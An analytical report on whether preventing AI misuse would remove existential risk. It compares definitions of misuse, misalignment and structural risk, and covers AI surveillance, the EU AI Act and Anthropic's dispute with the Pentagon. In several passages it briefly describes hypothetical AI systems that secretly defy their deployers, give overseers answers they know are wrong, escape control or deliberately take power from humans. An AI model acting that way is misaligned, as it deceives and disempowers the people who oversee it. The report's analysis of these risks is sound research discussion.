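# Whether preventing the misuse of AI is enough to address existential risk

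## The question and the terms it depends on

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that a person causes on purpose by using an AI system. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice to ask for money misuses AI, and many would say the same of a government that runs face recognition on a crowd to find its critics. Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI leads to human extinction or to some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some misuse could be grave enough to end civilisation or cripple it permanently, but people disagree about whether misuse is the only source of existential risk from AI. If it is, preventing misuse would remove the risk. Many AI safety researchers reply that a developer (the organisation that trains an AI model) or a deployer (whoever puts the model to work, which may be the developer, a customer or a state) could lose control of a system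 without intending any harm, with catastrophic results.

That reply appears in its common form in AISafety.info's *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?*, an entry on a question-and-answer website about existential risk from AI. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started the project, according to its launch post, *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, and a team of specialists and volunteers runs it. They take the surveillance worry seriously. AI can search all the phone calls and camera footage of a city, quickly and cheaply, to build a profile of one resident, a job that used to take a great deal of human labour. Mass recording also lets the authorities look back at what people did before anyone suspected them. With autonomous weapons added, a state might make dissent virtually impossible. (The worry is still current: the prediction in Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance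 Is Being Supercharged* (2026) is of systems that notice a jaywalker, tie the offence to an official record and alert the authorities in real time.)

The team writes in the entry's last sentence that measures against such misuse are important but not sufficient, because "even well-intentioned actors have the potential to accidentally pose an existential risk" when they deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The team attributes this risk to misalignment, which means that the system pursues aims its developer or deployer did not intend.

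As stated, the thesis has only a one-word reason to support it, and it comes from people who have already chosen which part of the problem to work on. AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* limits the site's subject to extinction-scale dangers from future systems that act in ways their designers and users did not intend, and sets aside systems that follow harmful instructions. That focus doesn't make the thesis wrong, but the thesis needs support from elsewhere.

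AISafety.info's *What about people misusing AI?* argues partly by analogy that harm does not require malice. People use fire to cook and to burn down villages, but a fire can also spread through a city when nobody wanted it to, and a reactor can melt down under a well-meaning operator. The analogy does not show that accidental harm could be existential, since people rebuild cities and no meltdown has come close to ending civilisation. For that, the article relies on the claim that an advanced AI system, unlike fire, might pursue goals of its own and be powerful enough to outmanoeuvre humanity, while nobody currently knows how to specify safe goals and have such a system follow them. If that is right, the operators' good intentions are not much protection. The article concludes that a good outcome requires both coordination to stop bad actors and a solution to the alignment problem, without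 which nobody could use powerful AI safely.

Other writers argue that solving alignment would not be enough either. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends the view that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, and adds that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) argues that humanity could solve alignment completely and still cause an existential catastrophe through its choices about how to use the technology. Writers define misuse in several different ways. The Center includes reckless deployment without adequate safeguards, so its definition is broader than AISafety.info's.

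### Existential and recoverable disasters

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they reach) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". AISafety.info's *What are existential risks (x-risks)?* takes a shorter definition from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*: "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". The wording in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) is close to Bostrom's.

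Three cases show what counts as an existential catastrophe. In the first, a terrorist designs a virus that kills everyone. This counts because it causes extinction. In the second, a world government gains such complete control over its subjects that nobody can ever overthrow it, and it never decays from within. Everyone is alive, but this still counts because humanity has lost the better futures it might have had. Ord, as summarised in an EA Forum entry, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and unrecoverable dystopia, and this case belongs in the last category. The third case, which comes from Bostrom, is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade. He calls it extremely horrible and notes that it could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. It does not count as existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

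The world government and the ten-year Reich might be equally cruel, but they differ in whether there is a way out. That difference also matters for surveillance. AISafety.info's *What are accident and misuse risks?* treats invasive surveillance as a real problem but not necessarily an existential one on its own, although it could form part of a totalitarian lock-in, which nobody could later undo. A person can think AI surveillance is a grave wrong and want it stopped without considering it an existential risk.

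Not every definition of existential catastrophe includes dystopias. Hilary Greaves compares several definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and observes that people who analyse existential risk are at least equally concerned about outcomes that leave humans alive but would be similarly bad. Some definitions try to capture those outcomes through the loss of value, others through the loss of potential. The choice matters here because, if only extinction counted, permanent tyranny would not be an existential catastrophe, and the kind of government misuse that worries people most would no longer add to existential risk. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions include permanent tyranny.

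These definitions don't mention intention. Bostrom's list of ways humanity might come to a sudden end includes both the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and "badly programmed superintelligence", a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over humans and the wrong goals. In his example, somebody asks such a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This thought experiment from 2002 shows that a catastrophe nobody intended fits the concept as well as any other, though it is not evidence that one will happen.

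Bostrom also treats risk as relative to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because, given what was known then, the probability was not zero. By this standard, AISafety.info's claim that a well-intentioned deployer can "pose an existential risk" is easier to satisfy than it first looks. The deployer's system need not actually destroy anything, as long as nobody, on present knowledge, could reasonably put the chance of that at zero. The claim can therefore be true whether the risk is large or small.

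### Alignment, and whose wishes count

In the narrow sense, a system is aligned if it tries to do what its developer or deployer wants, and misaligned if it pursues aims they did not intend. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this narrow kind of alignment "intent alignment". The definition concerns what a system tries to do, so a medical system that does its best for a patient but recommends the wrong drug, because it lacks a fact about the patient, has made a mistake and is not misaligned. Bostrom's calculating machine is misaligned because the person who set the problem never wanted an answer with those consequences, and more information about arithmetic would not have helped.

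This definition doesn't require the wishes to be good. If a secret police force deploys a system to identify dissidents from their messages, and the system does so accurately and as intended, it is aligned. If the system secretly leaves some names off the list for a purpose the police never intended, it is misaligned, even if most people would be glad of the result. Whose wishes a system should follow is a separate question of ethics and politics. The person or group whose goals the system is there to pursue is sometimes called its alignment target. Even if engineers learned to align a system precisely with its target, the wrong people could still choose that target.

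Some writers use "aligned" more broadly, for a system that does what is good for humanity as a whole. That usage can rule out the present question by definition, because a system that always did what was good for humanity would refuse to serve the secret police, so nobody could misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's warning that people could misuse aligned AGI makes sense only if a system can be aligned with someone and still be dangerous to everyone else.

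The narrow sense can also include cases where a malicious deployer loses control. A regime might build a system to dominate its neighbours and find that the system has other aims. Misalignment would be the immediate cause of the catastrophe, but an effective ban on such projects would have prevented it. Some scenarios therefore count as both misuse and misalignment, and anyone dividing the total risk between the two has to specify where these scenarios go.

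### What "sufficient" could mean

People who say that preventing misuse is enough, or that it isn't, may have any of three claims in mind.

On the elimination reading, ending misuse would remove all existential risk from AI, so *r*, the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI if nobody misused it, is 0.

On the threshold reading, preventing misuse is enough if the remaining risk, *r*, is no greater than some level *t* that people are prepared to accept. There is no obvious value for *t*, but Ord's estimates offer a possible yardstick. According to AISafety.info, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century within an order of magnitude of 1 in 10,000 from natural causes, and at about 1 in 6 from human causes. Some people might find AI acceptable if it adds no more risk than nature already poses, while others might accept more in return for the benefits,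 or refuse to accept any avoidable chance of extinction.

On the priority reading, the claim is that putting additional money, political attention and skilled people, all of which are limited, into preventing misuse would reduce the total risk more than putting them into anything else, including alignment research. The size of *r* does not settle this, because effort may achieve less on a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce than on a smaller one that can be reduced.

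One of the three readings can be true while the other two are false, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 10 per cent, of which 8 points come from misuse and 2 from misalignment, with no scenario under both headings. If misuse ended and nothing else changed, 2 per cent would remain, so the elimination reading is false. The threshold reading is also false if *t* is Ord's figure for natural risk, because 2 per cent is two hundred times that figure. The priority reading may well be true if a given budget could remove either a quarter of the misuse risk (2 points) or half of the misalignment risk (1 point). If misalignment instead accounted for 8 points and misuse for only 2, preventing misuse could still be the better use of the budget, for example if the money would halve the misuse risk (1 point) but remove only a twentieth of the misalignment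 risk (0.4 points).

The same evidence can count heavily against one of these readings and little against another. One credible route to catastrophe without misuse is enough to refute the elimination reading, and AISafety.info's sentence, which uses the words "have the potential to", means only that such a route exists. Refuting the threshold reading requires showing that the remaining risk is larger than people should accept, which takes an estimate of probability and a judgement about values. Evidence that an AI system defied a well-meaning deployer might not affect the priority reading, because it would not show how much risk a year of alignment research or a year of work against misuse would remove.

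Bostrom accepted that nanotechnology accidents were possible but considered accidental misuse a smaller concern than malicious misuse, because engineers could prevent accidents in many ways, such as by making the tiny machines depend on a feedstock that does not exist in the wild. He added that an arms race might not allow such care. The same reasoning applies to AI only if engineers have comparable precautions for a system that pursues its own goals, and AISafety.info holds that they currently don't.

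Critics of the emphasis on alignment mostly argue about priorities. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that the field invests too much in alignment, and that the biggest existential risk is humans "deliberately using power stupidly, selfishly or both". Someone could accept this comparison and still agree that *r* is above zero. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that artificial superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to building dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. He adds that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, money spent on alignment could raise the total risk, and the priority reading could hold even if most of the danger came from misalignment.

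Priorities can also be a matter of degree. AISafety.info's surveillance entry quotes Buck Shlegeris, who works on alignment, as rating the risks of AI-enabled totalitarianism "at least 10% as important" as the risks he works on. His figure is a lower bound, and it covers only importance. The priority reading also requires knowing how much difference the next year of work could make.

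## What counts as misuse

The size of *r*, the existential risk that would remain if nobody misused AI, depends partly on which disasters count as misuse. If the leaders of an AI company used its own model to seize and keep control of a country, most people would call that misuse, but the definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) excludes it. If a company skipped its safety tests and its system did enormous damage that nobody wanted, many people would call that an accident, but the Center on Long-Term Risk counts reckless deployment as misuse. Reclassifying cases like these changes *r* without making the world any safer.

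### Four definitions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse risks as the possibility that people "use AI in an unethical manner", and add that the clearest cases involve malice. Their examples include faked video for political disruption and drones that work as mobile bombs. They contrast misuse with accidents, in which AI systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways, such as when a self-driving car crashes because it misunderstands its surroundings. They argue that analysts who consider only misuse and accidents overlook structure, meaning the incentives and pressures that a technology creates or that affect how people deploy it. Because their standard for misuse is ethical, it applies to anyone, including developers and governments. It is also vague, since two people can agree on every fact about a spying operation and still disagree about whether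 it is wrong, and therefore about whether it is misuse.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the term "malicious use" for cases in which "individuals or groups intentionally use AIs to cause harm". This is one of the paper's four sources of catastrophic risk, and the only one whose cause is intentional. The AI race has a structural cause, because competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risks, such as a laboratory leaking a dangerous model, are accidental. Rogue AIs, which people cannot control, have an internal cause, because the problem lies in the system itself. Deliberately releasing an uncontrolled AI agent to do damage still counts as malicious use, because the person who released it intended the damage.

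Shah and colleagues add a condition about the developer. They define misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system "to cause harm, against the intent of the developer". Using the system can mean asking it for something, modifying it or deploying it. Their example is a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Because they group risks by the countermeasures that work against them, they distinguish misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where it is the AI system. Their other two areas are mistakes and structural risks, and they acknowledge that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything.

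Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (2024), the full report behind the Center's summary, gives the broadest definition. It defines misuse as "scenarios where human decision-making is the main cause of catastrophe", whether or not anyone intends harm. In one story where nobody does, companies compete to sell profitable but unreliable AI systems. Errors accumulate in medicine, social work and diplomacy, and governments become too weak and confused to stop dangerous AI from spreading. The definition excludes catastrophes in which the AI acts in ways that "clearly and directly go against the decisions of its operators".

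### Misalignment and mistakes

Older writing classes all harm that nobody intended as "accidents". Shah and colleagues divide most of these cases by what the AI system knew. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong. In a mistake, the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm the developer didn't intend, as with the medical system that lacked a fact about its patient.

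"Knowing" has an unusually wide meaning here. Shah and colleagues call a harmful output misaligned if it happens for an *intrinsic* reason, one present in the system or its training process, that the designers would not endorse. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the outside world. If an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the system, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake. A model that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority is misaligned even if it could not describe its bias, because the bias is in the model and researchers could in principle find it in the internal activity.

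The biased loan model has no long-term plan, so "misalignment" here covers more than the pursuit of unintended aims. Shah and colleagues worry most about a much narrower case, in which a powerful system pursues a long-term goal that it knows differs from what people want, and deliberately takes power away from humans to achieve it.

They consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, already works well against errors with no adversary behind them. They make two exceptions. An AI system doing scientific research might invent something disastrous without realising the danger, and armed forces under competitive pressure might deploy AI where a single error has extreme consequences. Either catastrophe could happen without anyone misusing the system and without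 the system having bad aims, so mistakes also contribute to *r*.

### The same cases under each definition

Four cases show where the definitions differ. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a state-linked group it called GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's Claude model for espionage. The other three cases are hypothetical. In the first, a developer uses its own model to seize power. In the second, a reckless developer deploys a system without adequate safeguards, and the system escapes its control. In the third, a would-be dictator uses an AI system to attempt conquest, and the system turns out to have other aims.

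The entries below come from applying each definition's wording to the case. The writers did not classify these four cases themselves.

| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Martin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 spies with Claude | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse in kind, but far below the existential scale he studies |
| A developer seizes power with its own model | Misuse | Misuse | Not misuse, and in none of the four areas | Misuse |
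| A reckless developer loses control of its system | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | Not misuse: a rogue AI, with organisational or race causes | Misalignment, or a mistake if the system did not know | Not misuse |
| A would-be dictator's AI is misaligned | Misuse in motive, accident in outcome | Misuse in motive, rogue AI in outcome | Misalignment, and also misuse if another organisation developed the model | Not misuse |

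GTG-1002 counts as misuse under all four definitions, because it involved an outside user, a hostile purpose and a developer that objected. The ethical standard applies least clearly, since the state behind the group might regard its own spying as legitimate, though it could hardly deny that the spying was deliberate or that Anthropic opposed it.

A developer's seizure of power is hard to place in Shah and colleagues' four areas of risk. They do not discuss such a case under misuse, so this is an inference from their wording. If a developer uses its own model to take over a country, that is not misuse, because the harm is not against the developer's intent. It is not misalignment or a mistake, because both also require harm that the developer did not intend. Nor is it structural, because they reserve that area for harm that no human or AI intends. This deliberate catastrophe therefore falls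 outside all four areas, and a state that trained its own surveillance model to crush dissent could too.

Oddly, the wording also makes misuse inside the company depend on the board's approval. An executive who secretly uses the model for a coup against the board's wishes is a user acting against the developer's intent, so the coup is misuse, but the same coup would not be misuse if the board approved it.

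Shah and colleagues chose this definition because they were writing an engineering plan for a developer. Their measures against misuse include training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious use, restricting access and protecting the model's files from theft. The developer controls all of these, and none of them would stop a developer that wanted to do harm. The definition works well for planning such measures, but it is much less suitable for asking whether ending misuse would end the existential risk, because people who hope it would presumably want to stop power-hungry companies too. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a company seizing power among its routes to totalitarianism.

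In the third case the Center's two documents seem to disagree. Its summary counts reckless deployment as misuse, but Martin leaves out AI that acts against its operators' decisions, as an escaped system presumably does. The summary also describes the uses it covers as harmful even when the AI is "technically aligned". Read together, the two documents count the reckless use of an obedient system and leave out the reckless release of a disobedient one. (Someone could also stretch Zwetsloot and Dafoe's phrase "unethical manner" to cover gross recklessness, although their own contrast between misuse and unintended behaviour points the other way.)

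In their chapter on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice. In their example, a research team hoping to save lives publishes an AI system with biological capabilities, which someone else could then use to develop a weapon. Stopping either the reckless team or the malicious weapon-maker would prevent the attack, but when a system escapes on its own, there is no malicious person to stop.

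### The dispute over "accident" and "misuse"

Reckless developers are also central to an argument about whether to sort AI disasters into accidents and misuse at all. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects that the two terms hide negligence and competitive pressure. Without regulation, he expects companies to deploy AI carelessly and ignore the harm to everyone else. Calling a resulting disaster an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests that someone intended the disaster, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some existential risk in return for a large personal benefit, which neither term describes.

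Probably few people want to destroy the world, but the exceptions are important. The chapter on malicious use by Hendrycks and colleagues opens with the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released poison gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that once many people have access to a sufficiently destructive technology, one such person or group is enough to cause a catastrophe.

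Part of the disagreement with Krueger was about what "accident" implies. Commenting on Krueger's post, Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody in particular had done wrong. Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally drives into a shop. These examples show that an accident can be somebody's fault, but they don't refute the narrower complaint Krueger later added to his post, that he objects less to the words "accident" and "misuse" than to treating them as the only two options.

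Byrnes also asked what Krueger would call a distinction that doesn't depend on blame. If an AGI kills every human, the people who switched it on either wanted that to happen or didn't. Byrnes says newcomers tend to assume the discussion is about people who wanted it, however often he insists that he means the other case. This is the distinction that matters for whether preventing misuse is enough. A company can be grossly negligent, and deserve Krueger's anger, without wanting the outcome, and measures aimed only at people who want disasters would not have stopped it.

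Rob Bensinger, another participant, distinguished misuse from accidents by whether the developers intended the bad thing that the AGI did. He counted the case of a would-be dictator who fails to solve alignment as an accident, because what someone wanted to do with an AI doesn't matter if they are completely unable to achieve it. Events will unfold much as in any other accident. That seems right about what happens after the dictator switches the system on, but it is less convincing about prevention, since a ban on such projects could still have averted the catastrophe.

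Bensinger objected to the term "accident" because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate. He also argued against replacing it with "recklessness", which someone else had suggested. A researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" may not feel reckless and may conclude that the warning is about other people. The label also draws attention to the developer's psychology and away from the properties of the AI system.

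Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" covers only outcomes that the developers sought, or also outcomes that they knew about or could have predicted. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, gives a scale from the law that helps separate these cases. The scale runs from intent, which roughly matches misuse, through oblique intent (the person knows that the harm will follow as a side effect), recklessness (the person knows there is a chance of harm) and negligence (the person should have known), to accident (nobody could have expected the person to know). The people Krueger describes mostly belong in the middle of this scale, so a choice between "accident" and "misuse" would wrongly place them at one end or the other.

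Byrnes eventually agreed that "accident" and "misuse" do not make a good dichotomy. His example was a war that kills everyone, fought between two countries that each have an AGI that does what its generals want. He would not call this an AGI accident, because the systems did what their designers intended, but he would not necessarily call it misuse either. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers intended human extinction. Martin's definition of misuse covers the war because human decisions caused it, and he names an extinction-level war fought with aligned AI as a typical misuse risk. On the legal scale, the generals intended the enemy's deaths but were at most reckless about the extinction.

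### The test for structural risk

Krueger believes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. To tell whether a risk is structural, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest imagining that one person or organisation had behaved differently. In a case of possible misuse, this could be a malicious individual who lacked the motive or the access, and in a possible accident, a more careful or competent engineer. If either change would have made the harm much less likely, it makes sense to aim policy at that individual or engineer. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

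Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which uses almost the same test. In it, Shah and colleagues count a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 shows how the test works and where it gets difficult. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the project. One engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved the victim's life. But the same pressures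 would have acted on the next engineer and the next car, so the risk of a similar crash might have remained high. The answer therefore depends on whether the test is applied to this crash or to the risk of similar crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are mainly interested in the risk, so they count the pressures as part of the cause.

The same applies to the reckless developer whose system escapes. If a rival was three months behind and about to take the same risk, caution by the first company would only have delayed the disaster, so the cause is largely structural. If nobody else was close, the company's own carelessness explains most of what happened. Applying the test requires knowing what the rival would have done, which is often unclear even afterward and mostly guesswork beforehand.

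Some structural risks arise even when nobody misuses AI and every AI system works as intended. In an example from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, AI becomes good enough at analysing data for states to track one another's nuclear missiles and submarines. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate then has a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. The resulting war might not involve any AI system, but if it ended civilisation, AI would still have contributed to an existential catastrophe. So *r* includes more than misalignment, and preventing misuse and solving alignment together would not necessarily reduce it to zero.

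*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, though, describes structure primarily as a perspective that people can also apply to accidents and misuse, so structural risk should not be treated as a separate portion of the total. For example, a researcher might publish a model because careers reward publication, and a propagandist might then use it to spread false stories. This case involves both a bad incentive and a malicious user. The post therefore holds that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. Krueger recommends the post as a good introduction, but his own claim about "the large majority" is about proportions. He could restate it as saying that bad incentives play an important part in most routes to catastrophe. That is plausible, and it leaves open how many of those routes also involve somebody who means harm.

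### The definition from here on

In this report, misuse means harm that a person causes on purpose by using AI, regardless of who developed the system or whether the developer objects. Of the causes of risk that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, this is closest to the intentional one. It is also close to the wording of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 nations and international organisations support. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association for security professionals, that report defines misuse as intentionally using an AI system to cause harm or for criminal purposes, and its other two categories are malfunctions and systemic risks.

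"On purpose" includes harm that a person knows will come with getting what they want, which lawyers call oblique intent. It does not include recklessness or negligence. The person also doesn't have to see the result as harm. A ruler who makes his subjects permanently obedient harms them on purpose, even if he sincerely believes obedience is good for them.

The other definitions would bias the answer. If a use counted as misuse only when the developer objected to it, a company's deliberate seizure of power would be part of the risk that remains after misuse is prevented. Critics could then show that preventing misuse is not enough by citing something that nearly everyone regards as misuse. Counting recklessness as misuse would bias the answer the other way, because preventing misuse would then include preventing careless deployment by well-meaning people, which is the danger critics say it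 leaves out. Under an ethical standard, disagreements about right and wrong would become disagreements about the size of the risk.

Intentions are hard to observe, and a company that wanted to seize power would probably claim to be protecting the public. This makes misuse hard to prove in a particular case, but it matters less when estimating what risk would remain if misuse stopped.

If the would-be dictator's system is misaligned and causes a catastrophe he did not want, then by outcome it is a case of misalignment, as Bensinger says. But it does not count towards *r*, because in a world without misuse he would never have switched the system on. The case is evidence that misalignment is dangerous, but it cannot show that preventing misuse would be insufficient. Only a catastrophe that begins with someone who was not trying to harm anyone could show that.

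## When surveillance, censorship and social control are classed as misuse

A government that monitors its citizens usually claims to be protecting them, and it may have passed a law that permits the monitoring. If misuse is harm that someone causes on purpose, officials and their critics can agree on what an AI system does and still disagree about whether anyone is misusing it. The disagreement affects *r*, because a permanent tyranny built with AI is part of the risk that remains after misuse ends, unless building it counts as misuse.

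### What AI changes in each practice

Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about what people do. In *AI and Mass Spying* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go, whom they meet and what they buy, from spying, which records what they say, for example through a hidden microphone. Phones and the internet made it easy to surveil whole populations, because devices log movements and purchases automatically. Spying still took human labour, since somebody had to listen to the recordings and understand them. Schneier expects AI to remove that limit, because a language model can summarise millions of conversations and answer questions about them. An official could ask who complained about a minister this month, then ask what one of those people had said over the previous five years.

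According to OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), a user with suspected links to a Chinese government body asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a surveillance system. The system would analyse the travel and police records of Uyghurs and other people the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI banned the account. The request is evidence that someone wanted such a system, but it doesn't show that anyone built it.

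Censorship is control over what people may publish or read. Older software looks for forbidden words and known images, so writers get past it with puns, allusions and deliberate misspellings. A language model can classify a passage by its meaning. *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (TechCrunch, 2025) describes a leaked collection of 133,000 examples for a language model designed to flag politically sensitive text, including complaints about rural poverty and about police who extort money from businesses. One example, which a list of banned words would probably have missed, used the old idiom "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter" to hint that power does not last.

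Social control is the use of monitoring, rewards, penalties and restricted information to make a population comply, so it can include surveillance and censorship. AI makes it possible to assess people individually and attach consequences to the results. In March 2025 Axios reported, in *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students who appear "pro-Hamas"*, that the US State Department planned AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. Officials said they were looking for supporters of a terrorist organisation. Free-speech advocates objected that software cannot reliably tell such support from other opinions about the war in Gaza. Even an accurate system would give foreign students a reason to post less about politics, and the two sides would dispute whether that was a purpose of the programme or a side effect.

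### Where the classifications put them

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts the risks named in many earlier frameworks, places all three practices under "malicious actors and misuse", in subdomain 4.1, which covers disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. The description mentions "malicious surveillance" and automated censorship, and requires an aim of manipulating politics, opinion or behaviour. Whoever applies the category must judge what counts as malicious, which is hard. The repository also has separate subdomains for the loss of privacy and the centralisation of power. A city's face-recognition network could go under any of the three, depending on whether the person classifying it looks at the operators' purpose, the exposed data or the effect on who governs.

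The International AI Safety Report 2026 does not clearly place state surveillance in any of its categories. Its sections on malicious use cover criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. A government that deliberately uses AI to persecute its critics would meet the report's general definition of misuse, but none of these sections is devoted to it. The 2025 edition included a section on privacy under systemic risks.

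*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offers a category that fits states better. It separates misuse for destruction, such as a lone attacker making a biological weapon, from misuse for seizing power. Under the second category, Amodei discusses surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons, and he includes democracies and AI companies among the possible abusers, as well as autocracies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his call for "bright red lines" against such abuse within democracies, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Under this classification, a state can misuse AI lawfully, and a developer can misuse its own model, which the Google DeepMind definition rules out.

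The European Union's AI Act instead bans particular practices, whatever the motive. Article 5 prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the behaviour that produced the score. It also prohibits building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras, and using only a personality profile to predict that a person will commit a crime. None of the prohibitions specifically targets censorship.

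Article 5 also bans police from using remote, real-time systems to identify people in public places by their faces or other bodily features, with some exceptions. Police may use them to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The Act treats searching old recordings as a high-risk use and attaches conditions to it rather than banning it in the same way, so the ability to look back through someone's past, which worries Schneier, is regulated less strictly.

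The Act's largest gap on this subject is in Article 2, which excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A security service could therefore do things that Article 5 forbids a city council to do, although other laws would still bind the service. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose, so a government that tracks dissidents with a tool built to track them is not misusing it under this definition.

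### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

These differences became a practical problem when a democratic government, the United States, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

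The District Court for the Northern District of California set out the following background as undisputed fact. The policy governing the department's use of Claude was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model.

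In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Its objection to surveillance was also partly about reliability, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it also objected that AI would allow kinds of domestic surveillance that legislators did not foresee when they wrote the current rules, and a more reliable model would make that problem worse even as it resolved the concerns about reliability.

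The department's argument was mainly about who decides how it uses AI. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

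Both sides may have been sincere. A buyer can reasonably object to needing a supplier's permission, even for something it has no plans to do. Plans, officials and laws change, so it is also reasonable for a supplier to want a prohibition in writing. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, presents the department's side. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical military technology creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

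Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed in early March.

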